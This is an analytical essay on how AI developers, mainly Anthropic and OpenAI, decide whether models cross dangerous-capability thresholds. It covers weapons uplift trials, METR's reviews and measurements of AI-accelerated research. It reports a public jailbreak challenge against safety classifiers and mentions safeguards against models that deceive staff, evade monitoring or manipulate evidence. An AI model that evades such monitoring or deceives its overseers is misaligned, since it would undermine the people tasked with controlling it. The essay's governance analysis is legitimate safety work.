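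Anthropic described more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. A second person had to approve any employee's access to them, and staff computers ran only approved software. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Because model weights are very large files, copying them out would take a long time, and a thief would be more likely to get caught. The standard was meant to protect against criminal groups and terrorists, but not against the most capable state attackers or, after an amendment made days before the launch, some insiders.

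Deciding whether these measures were good enough also required judgment. The policy required Anthropic to be "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that people could reasonably interpret this phrase in several ways. Anthropic took it to mean putting significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, because it saw no sound basis for a numerical target.

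The best evidence came from a public challenge in which people tried to get a model protected by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and they took about 50 hours each on average. Anthropic warned that the later classifiers protecting Opus 4 might be easier to defeat, because they were smaller and it had tuned them to block fewer harmless requests.

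Anthropic treated a modest doubt about the model's safety as enough to require safeguards, even though it expected those safeguards to make an attack much harder but not impossible. This is sensible if the safeguards can improve with use, but "ASL-3" does not mean that the danger was gone.

### Why Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic had to meet the same burden of proof for Sonnet 4, and it concluded that it had. Deloitte found the model about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4. Sonnet 4's uplift was 1.70, only slightly above the older model's 1.53 under the same rubric. On the assumptions used above for Opus 4, Sonnet 4's true uplift was probably between about 1.2 and 2.5, all below 2.8.

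The case was still far from complete. Sonnet 4 scored between 50 and 80 percent on both long virology tasks, a range in which Anthropic's criteria called for more evaluation. The acquisition trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned further tests but didn't expect them to change the decision.

Anthropic was in effect comparing Sonnet 4 with a model it had already cleared. This is a practical way to judge a small improvement, but many small improvements can add up to a dangerous one. Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic declined to treat a biology test as strong evidence, partly because comparisons with earlier models can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of a threshold.

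### Reversing the designation

The designation was officially provisional. Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. It set no date for reaching a conclusion.

Anthropic released an updated model, Claude Opus 4.1, in August 2025. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) again describes ASL-3 as a precautionary measure and refers readers to the May decision for the reasons. Opus 4.1 was too small an advance to require a new full assessment under the policy, so Anthropic ran some automated tests voluntarily and kept the designation.

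The policy allowed this. In a footnote, Anthropic had anticipated a "substantial period" in which it could neither show that its models were close to the threshold nor rule out the risk, and so would choose to apply the safeguards.

### Epoch AI's critique

A few weeks after the launch, Ho and Berg (2025) concluded in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, that leading developers' biological tests did not provide strong evidence that AI could help amateurs make biological weapons. Benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological tests, and models quickly reach high scores on most public benchmarks. A low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but it is unclear what a high score means, because a benchmark leaves out so much of the real task.

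They found the acquisition trial hard to interpret. Anthropic did not explain how it had arrived at 2.8 and 5, and it kept the grading rubric private. The upper figure also looked odd. With a control group at 25 percent, an uplift of 5 would mean a score of 125 percent. If the scale ended at 100, no model could have exceeded an uplift of 4, so the trial could never have shown the significant added risk it was looking for. (Anthropic gave an alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. This may be the 80 percent average that it had registered for the earlier trial, and a model could have reached that, but the company didn't define the term.)

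Ho and Berg also pointed out that nobody in the trial had to handle a pathogen or acquire laboratory equipment, steps that skeptics think would stop most amateurs. Written plans can't settle whether the skeptics are right. Even a laboratory trial might not, because it would supply equipment that a real attacker would have to find, and its participants would probably have less time and motivation than a real attacker.

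Anthropic can reasonably defend some of its secrecy. A detailed rubric for a weapons plan would help someone write such a plan, and the company shared its full assessment with outside partners. Ho and Berg accepted some of this, but pointed out that disclosing the range of possible scores would help nobody build a weapon.

Anthropic was also more open than its competitors. According to Ho and Berg, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not specified a cut-off for any of their biological tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

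More importantly, Anthropic didn't need strong evidence of danger. Its policy required safeguards unless it could show that the model was safe, and weak, ambiguous tests can't show that. For this reason, Ho and Berg themselves considered the activation "largely justified". They also noted that developers have an incentive to underreport dangerous capabilities, because finding them creates work and delay. Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 went against that incentive, so outsiders have less reason to distrust it.

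But Anthropic relied on the same kind of evidence to decide that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3 and Opus 4 did not need ASL-4. Those decisions favored the company and required it to show that the models were safe, so missing details about the tests are a much more serious problem there. If the unpublished rubric was too harsh on the plans in the acquisition trial, for instance, ASL-3 was still the right choice for Opus 4, but ASL-2 may have been wrong for Sonnet 4.

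### OpenAI and ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and complete long tasks by itself. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. An OpenAI staff member quoted in Fortune (2025) thought that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

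The test results were mixed here too. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting, although all of them beat the average human. It scored higher than the other models on open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but below the median expert with a PhD. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found that the agent performed similarly to OpenAI's earlier o3 model except on tasks that involved combining many sources. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of that kind, while o3 averaged 1.5.

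Seven biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the system that didn't refuse requests. They thought it could considerably help people with laboratory experience by reducing days of research to minutes. Novices would still need practical skills, and the system made mistakes that could set back a moderately experienced person by months. OpenAI's threshold for High capability concerns novices, so these results didn't clearly show that the system had reached it.

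OpenAI based its decision largely on the trend. Its earlier models had been "on the cusp" of High capability, and it reasoned that a series of improvements could bring a model to that threshold even if each looked minor. This reasoning addresses the weakness in Anthropic's treatment of Sonnet 4. A developer that only compares each model with the previous one may never find an improvement large enough to justify acting.

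But the argument from small steps gives no way to tell which step should count. If o3 was already on the cusp and performed about as well on many of the tests, OpenAI could have taken the same precaution with o3 several months earlier. A stricter burden of proof would probably have required it to. OpenAI's framework let the Safety Advisory Group weigh the evidence as a whole, and the group could reasonably have seen the ability to browse and combine sources as a meaningful difference. The readiness of the safeguards could also have influenced the group. Outsiders can't tell which of these mattered more.

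*Risky Business*, an analysis by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praises OpenAI for classifying the system as High without definitive evidence and recommends the approach to other developers. OpenAI soon used nearly identical wording for the reasoning version of GPT-5, and in early 2026 it took the same approach to GPT-5.3-Codex's cybersecurity capabilities.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

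Google DeepMind defines its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, as levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* adds an intermediate option through "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold that signals when a model may be approaching one of these levels.

The Decoder reports that Google thought Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a reasoning model it released in August 2025, might have reached the alert threshold for the first level of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That level covers significant help to people with few resources, much like the thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI. Google was therefore unsure about an earlier step than Anthropic was with Opus 4, because the alert comes before the level itself.

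According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policy documents, Google found in 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold in cybersecurity but not the critical level, and that safeguards remained active.

This gives outsiders more information than a single "cannot rule out" category would. They learn that the model has become more capable and that the company still believes it is below the level of concern. But the company can also classify a result as worrying without conceding that the model needs everything the critical level requires. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model that was uncomfortably close to the threshold got the full ASL-3 safeguards. Google can acknowledge that a model is close to the critical level and still judge that it hasn't reached it, so the strength of evidence required for that second judgment matters a great deal.

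### Ready safeguards make caution easier

Precaution was a good choice for Opus 4. The safeguards were narrow, and Anthropic expected them to add only moderate computing costs and block few legitimate requests. Waiting for proof would have meant waiting for a long laboratory study or an actual attack. In the earlier example, where missing a dangerous model was 49 times as bad as adding needless safeguards, a 2 percent chance of danger was enough to justify the safeguards. Few people who had read the test results could have been confident that the chance was lower.

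Anthropic could act so readily because it had already done much of the work on ASL-3. If ASL-3 had not been ready, the policy would have required interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking the model's answers on certain subjects. If those weren't possible, Anthropic would have had to replace the model with a weaker one. If it couldn't protect the weights, it would have had to delete them. It would also have had to pause training any comparable model until the security standard was in place. Anthropic expected to need the harshest of these measures only rarely.

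A developer that hasn't finished its safeguards could lose months of sales by conceding that it can't rule out a danger, so it has a strong incentive to decide that its evidence of safety is good enough. A developer that has finished them loses little by conceding this. Two companies with identical models and test results might therefore report different conclusions, with the less prepared company reporting that its model is safe. Outsiders shouldn't assume that a model without a precautionary designation is less dangerous than one that has it.

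Some of this is legitimate. If the only alternative to releasing a model is to withhold it, and withholding it costs 20 times as much as adding safeguards, the chance of danger needed to justify caution rises from 2 percent in the earlier example to 29 percent. But Anthropic's policy was supposed to make the need for safeguards depend on what the company could show about the model, regardless of what the safeguards would cost.

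Even inexpensive safeguards create problems for people other than the developer. A vaccine researcher whose question resembles a weapons question may get no answer, or may have to apply for an exemption that only established organizations can get. These restrictions last as long as the designation stays in place, even if the model was harmless all along.

### Doubts that are never resolved

Once the safeguards were in place, Anthropic had little reason to hurry to determine whether Opus 4 was above the threshold. A finding that it was above would not have changed its protections, and a finding that it was below would have let the company remove safeguards it expected to need for the next model anyway. Either finding would have required expensive research, so it made sense for the company to spend its effort elsewhere.

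Governments and other developers would have benefited from knowing whether Opus 4 could help novices make biological weapons, but they can learn from a precautionary designation only that one company was unsure. If the model could help, governments would need to know, and so would developers who publish their model weights, since anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. If it couldn't, tests that it nearly failed are too strict, and other companies may be restricting harmless models because of them.

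The threshold also becomes less useful over time. Once a developer can't rule out the danger in one model, it probably can't rule it out in the more capable models that follow, so they all get the same designation, whether they barely cross the threshold or far exceed it. A developer could reduce this problem by committing to publish, within, say, a year of each precautionary designation, either a conclusion or an explanation of what evidence is still missing. Anthropic funded longer studies of how much hands-on laboratory skill matters, which is the kind of research that could settle the question, but it attached no deadline to the designation.

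### When the next level has no safeguards

The burden of proof is hardest to apply at the next threshold up. Before Anthropic could release Opus 4 under ASL-3, it had to show that the model didn't need ASL-4. For weapons, that meant showing that the model could not substantially help a moderately funded state program with its own experts. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it would have to treat the model as if it had crossed that threshold too. But Anthropic had not yet specified the ASL-4 safeguards and had promised only to add more information in a future update, so it could not have adopted them as a precaution.

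Anthropic was confident that Opus 4 was far below this level and may well have been right, but the published evidence was thinner than for ASL-3. One expert questioned the model for two days and found it about as capable as a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4 also scored about the same as the older model on a test of creative biology, but Anthropic had no clear cut-off for that test and considered it weak evidence. On four of six computational tasks, all the models were clearly below the level of concern. On the other two, many answers were above it, though models could solve some of the tasks by looking up known results. Anthropic called its account of the threats at this level preliminary.

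The company could admit doubt about ASL-3 because it had safeguards ready, but the same admission about ASL-4 would have blocked the release. The burden of proof was supposed to protect the public most when the potential harm was greatest, but that was also when the company had the most to lose by concluding that it hadn't met the burden.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has this problem too. It requires safeguards for Critical capability even during development but doesn't specify them, and it calls for development to halt until the company specifies them. This settles what should happen in the meantime, but it makes a precautionary designation at that level far more disruptive than the one OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent.

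## Deciding when the tests have reached their ceiling

The tests of Claude Opus 4 could at least distinguish it from weaker models, and a still better model could have scored higher. Once models get nearly every question right, a test no longer shows such differences, a state that evaluators call saturation. If the imaginary developer's model scores 196 out of 200 and its successor scores 198, the successor could be slightly better or enormously better. (The last two questions may just have mistakes in the answer key.)

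In 2026 Anthropic had this problem with its threshold for automated AI research. The company worries that models able to do such research could speed up AI progress so much that all the other dangers develop very quickly. In February it judged a model to be below the threshold based mainly on staff impressions, including a survey of 16 employees. It then redefined the threshold as twice the normal rate of progress, and in November it determined that it had met this definition.

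### Tests that could no longer rule out a capability

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the threshold was the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The tasks included optimizing low-level code, forecasting time series, training a language model and writing a compiler. Anthropic had set scores in advance and could easily rule out the capability in a model that scored below them.

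Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had "roughly reached" those scores. On one task, where the cut-off was a 100-fold speed-up, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up using an experimental setup, according to the forum post *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*. Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of an expert's work.

As with the biological tests of Opus 4, a high score didn't show that Opus 4.6 could do the whole job. A researcher also has to keep a project going for weeks, which tasks of this length don't test. Anthropic therefore fell back on "qualitative impressions" of how the model handled long, complex work, and on the staff survey. It concluded that the model was still below the threshold.

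Another forum post, *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, objects that if a model passes every quantitative test for a capability, the developer should either presume the model has the capability or accept that it needed better tests. Presuming the capability goes too far, because Anthropic never designed these tests to show that a model could do a researcher's job. The objection that it needed better tests is harder to answer. Anthropic's policy at the time put the burden of proof on the company, and the tests no longer helped it meet that burden, so its case depended on the impressions and the survey.

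Anthropic had partly prepared for this. With the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than that one. These reports would meet the standard its policy set for models above the threshold, so that its compliance wouldn't depend on "difficult and subjective assessments" of what a model could do. The reasoning was similar when it applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution. But Anthropic still relied on the survey when it told the public that month, in its first Risk Report, that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

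### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey, because Anthropic shared the questions with METR. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told employees in the opening sentence that their answers would be one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest probability employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

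Eleven of the 16 employees chose that answer, and five gave a different one. Anthropic sent the five direct messages and reported that they had been thinking of "an easier or different threshold", or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. However, one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR proposed a more accurate summary, in which 15 employees put the chance below 50 percent and one did not say.

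The range of the lowest option matters more than the miscounted answer. Suppose all 15 employees thought there was a 20 percent chance that Opus 4.6 could soon do the job. All of them would have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have truthfully reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. In the earlier example, a 2 percent chance of danger was enough to justify safeguards, but in this survey an employee would have given the same answer at 2 percent as at 49.

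The follow-up messages could correct errors in only one direction, because nobody asked the 11 employees who answered "unlikely" to reconsider. Some of them may also have misunderstood the question, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure on the five. It still thought that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. The framing could have had a similar effect, since the key question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

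METR also doubted that employees could estimate these chances well, partly because of its own research on how AI affects programmers' productivity. It recommended a larger sample, which would give Anthropic a better measure of what its employees believe but would not show whether they are right. Its other suggestions included more neutral wording and an option for chances below 1 percent. It also proposed tracking measures that might show acceleration earlier, such as the efficiency of training algorithms.

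METR agreed with the Risk Report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but found that the report did not adequately support it. With only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. But by late April, METR had results from its own evaluations, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a risky field of research. That evidence is fairly strong, but much of it came from releasing the model, so Anthropic couldn't have used that part when deciding whether to release it.

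METR also thought Anthropic had asked too narrow a question. Even if a model can't replace a researcher, it could do all the programming, run the experiments and analyze the results while people choose the direction. Progress might then become much faster long before research is fully automated.

Outside evaluators were running out of difficult tests too. METR's best-known measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that followed Opus 4.6, was at the upper end of what METR could measure. Only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied primarily on information from Anthropic and on trends in earlier models. Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answers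 to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a small number of its own tests during ten business days of access to the model. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

### Twice the baseline rate of progress

One way around a saturated test is to measure how quickly a company's models are improving overall. In the policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two situations. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the second, AI progress has undergone a "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic defines by several conditions:

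- Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate.
- The rate is double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it achieved without such help over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computation or a general rise in productivity.
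- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' worth of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computation and algorithms that are three times as efficient, which together have the same effect as 3 × 3 = 9 times the computation. Two normal years bring a factor of 9 × 9 = 81, so at double the rate, one year must bring an 81-fold increase, not an 18-fold one.

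Suppose computation still only triples in that year. Algorithms then have to become 27 times as efficient, since 3 × 27 = 81. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress, because 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, so researchers in this example would have to triple the pace at which they improve algorithms to double overall progress.

Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling the rate of AI progress is "not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. Researchers need computation to test their ideas, so doubling their output of code and experiments doesn't double their discoveries. If labor and computation for experiments matter equally, doubling only the labor makes algorithmic progress about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2). In the example, where algorithms account for half of all progress, the overall rate would be only 1.2 times the baseline.

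### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered February to July and still rated the risk from automated research as low. But ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of it, points out that Anthropic was less confident in that rating because its best task-based tests were saturated. Anthropic's report also covered an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be more powerful than anything the company had released, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

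*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's public statement that its leading indicators showed acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". The company was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought its models were a key reason the faster pace had continued.

Anthropic sounded less sure in the private version it gave METR. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

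In the policy's example, an acceleration of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold increase in a year instead of 81-fold. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right. Anthropic's wording matched its central estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2. Because the threshold was exactly 2, Anthropic naturally reported which side it thought it was on, but readers also needed to know how close it was.

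In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15. It also agreed with Anthropic that the models of that date posed a low risk of catastrophe. These findings are compatible because METR regards the threshold as an early warning. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking Anthropic had not crossed it by then.

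Anthropic privately admitted that a crossing of the threshold was plausible. Under the burden of proof in its 2025 policy, it could hardly have then treated the threshold as unmet. Under the 2026 wording, the threshold is met if Anthropic determines that it is, so the same doubt was not enough to meet it. The new definition is much more precise about the rate of progress than the old one was about an entry-level researcher's work, but uncertainty alone no longer requires Anthropic to act.

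### METR's estimate for October

METR also investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff spent 11 weeks on this, from August 12 to October 29, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

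Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the score had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

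This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the tasks was distributed, because a rise from 80 to 90 percent on a benchmark may be a small gain or a large one, depending on how hard the last tasks are. With other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that either the index had scored Anthropic's earlier models too low or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

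The table converts these estimates into a year's growth, using the 9-fold baseline from the policy's example. (Anthropic's real baseline may differ.)

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 1 | 9-fold |
| METR's lowest alternative estimate | 1.1 | 11-fold |
| METR, with other developers' models | 1.4 | 22-fold |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 65-fold |
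| METR's figure from the private August report | 1.97 | 76-fold |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2 | 81-fold |
| METR's highest alternative estimate | 2.9 | 585-fold |

AP (2026) began its story with the central finding that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

The estimate also depended on which models METR could see. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.5 or more about six weeks earlier, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. A later card for one of its Haiku models gave about 1.7, and adding recent internal models brought the figure to about 1.9. The internal models made it much less plausible that capabilities had jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at the old pace, as someone who looked only at released models could argue.

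METR was less certain about the cause of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 80 percent is right and progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, progress would still have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

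### Had Anthropic already crossed it?

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in this investigation and saw only the public version. The day after METR published it, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. METR had found that progress was about twice as fast, and that AI was probably most of the reason it was still so fast. Cotra read these findings as satisfying the policy's main conditions.

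Whether they do depends partly on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended stretch before AI contributed much. Suppose the index rose by an average of 10 points a year over the earlier period, rose by 13 a year in its fastest stretch of three generations, and now rises by 20 a year. Progress is then twice the earlier average but only about 1.5 times the fastest earlier rate. METR warned that a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it was. It also takes judgment to decide which earlier models already had significant help from AI and so don't belong in the baseline.

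Cotra then worked out how much AI must be speeding up the researchers. If training computation grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra widened this to 2 to 3 times because the size and causes of the speed-up are uncertain. In a simple model where labor and computation for experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labor has to be the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. It also has to keep growing, because each new improvement is harder to find. Cotra roughly estimated the current speed-up in labor at 10 times.

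That seems to match informal polls in which Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. But they answered with emoji reactions to messages on the company's chat system, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) treats the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure also depends on the weight given to labor. If that weight were 70 percent instead of 50, the labor speed-up needed for algorithms to improve three times as fast would fall from 9 times to about 5. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. It is useful mainly for checking whether AI is the main cause of faster progress, because if AI were only doubling researchers' output, it couldn't account for most of a doubling in overall progress.

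Outsiders couldn't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers go faster. METR listed what it couldn't discuss and added that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". Brinsa recounts that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much."

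### The determination of November 10

Anthropic announced its decision in documents for a planned public sale of shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, was the first of three versions Zinner compares. The table also includes the August report and the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public Risk Report | Acceleration is below a factor of 2 |
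| October 26 | Original filing | Anthropic may not identify a significant acceleration until after it has occurred |
| November 2 | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has missed an acceleration before |
| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold |

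Anthropic based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence denying that any current model exceeded the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. In the United States, investors can sue over a serious misstatement in a document like this, which may help explain why the clearest statement appeared in it.

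Zinner points out that the last two entries in the table can both be true, though they look contradictory. The system card is about one model, while a rate of progress applies only to a series of models. Mythos 5.2 didn't seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, so it hadn't met the first condition, but the company could still expect its next few models to improve at twice the old rate.

A good reason to let expectations count is that a benchmark trend shows acceleration only after researchers have progressed faster and trained the models, so waiting for proof would delay the warning. Anthropic admitted in the filing that much of its evidence came from "lagging indicators".

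Expectations are also much harder to check. The definition sets no limit on how far ahead they can look, so someone who expects progress to double next month and someone who expects it to double in three years could both claim that it covers their view. The filing didn't identify the future models, the size of the acceleration or its date, and METR listed Anthropic's forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't discuss.

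This forecast, like the doubt about Opus 4, led Anthropic to concede a threshold. A company that wanted to avoid conceding could just as easily report that it didn't expect a doubling, and nobody outside could show that its forecast was wrong. (If progress had already doubled, the company would also have to dispute the measurements.)

The number 2 changed what people could argue about, though it didn't decide the matter by itself. When METR reviewed the February report, it could object that the survey was poorly designed, but nobody could say how far Opus 4.6 was from the threshold. By November, METR could calculate 1.97 and compare it with Anthropic's public wording. Cotra could explain why the published evidence seemed to show a crossing, and someone who disagreed could question the baseline or the 80 percent. Anthropic had also committed to a definition before METR made its estimate. If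 Anthropic had kept denying that progress had doubled while its models' scores rose at three times the old rate, it would have had to explain why those scores didn't count.

### What Anthropic had to do next

The threshold had few immediate consequences. For a company that meets it, Anthropic lists its own plans:

- It will complete ambitious security research projects to protect its systems against the best-resourced attackers.
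- It will keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, including suspicious behavior by employees or by AI systems. Anthropic calls this "eyes on everything".
- It will systematically assess its models' behavior, partly by examining their internal workings.
- It will improve its internal red teaming until it finds more ways around the safeguards than the participants in its paid program for outsiders.
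- It will publish its progress in Risk Reports, with at least one outside reviewer.

None of these plans requires Anthropic to stop training or withhold a model. They also overlap with its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets on which it will grade itself, not as "hard commitments". In the November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

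Its recommendations for the industry are much stricter. Under them, a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even users backed by a leading state wouldn't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its models or stealing their weights. This would probably require security at about the fourth of the five levels defined by RAND, a research organization. The developer should also be able to show that employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, couldn't use the models to cause catastrophic harm. It should argue that its models don't have dangerous goals, and allow for the possibility that the models have manipulated the evidence.

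Anthropic has promised to follow these recommendations only in some situations where it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same, so it could concede the threshold without putting any release at risk. By contrast, when it couldn't rule out weapons capabilities in Opus 4, it had to have specific safeguards in place before the launch. If meeting the research threshold had required a halt to training, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to keep describing the same evidence as "less than a factor of 2".

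## Interpreting a commitment after the result is known

Anthropic changed the meaning of its research threshold by rewriting the definition, so anyone could compare the two versions. A developer can also keep the same text and interpret it differently after seeing a result. Outsiders have more difficulty judging that kind of change, because people often notice a real ambiguity in a rule only when they first have to apply it.

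Suppose the imaginary developer commits, in one column of a table in its framework, to identity checks on all users once a model answers 160 questions correctly. The next column describes the risk that a model with this much knowledge, if it can also watch a user's hands through a camera, could coach a novice through an experiment. A new model scores 165 but can't process video. The developer releases it without identity checks, saying it always meant to require them only for models with both abilities. That explanation may well be true, but nobody outside the company had heard it before, and it spared the company a delay.

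OpenAI was in nearly the same position in February 2026.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment safeguards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. This programming model was also the first to pass the cut-offs on all three of OpenAI's main cybersecurity tests. In simulated attacks on computer networks, for example, it succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for the previous Codex model. OpenAI thought a model could pass all three tests and still fall short of High, but couldn't rule out that this one was High, so it took the same precaution as with ChatGPT agent.

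For a model at this level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires protection against theft and misuse. It also requires safeguards against misalignment, in which the model itself acts against its developer's wishes, such as by deceiving staff or evading monitoring. The dispute was about when OpenAI needs the misalignment safeguards.

| Passage | Wording |
|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, required safeguards | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" |
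| Preparedness Framework, description of the risk | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that could get around OpenAI's controls could undermine its ability to track and reduce all other risks |
| System card, intended meaning of the requirement | The safeguards are needed when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |

The condition about autonomy does appear in OpenAI's framework, but in the column that explains the risk, not the one that lists the safeguards. In a note in the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was "ambiguous" and promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions.

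Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence yet that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this, but it also had no robust tests for it and relied on substitutes. The security company Irregular tested the model on a set of challenges that involved planning and carrying out attacks in several stages, and the model solved none of them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, however, found that the model kept making progress on difficult security tasks after tens of hours of work.

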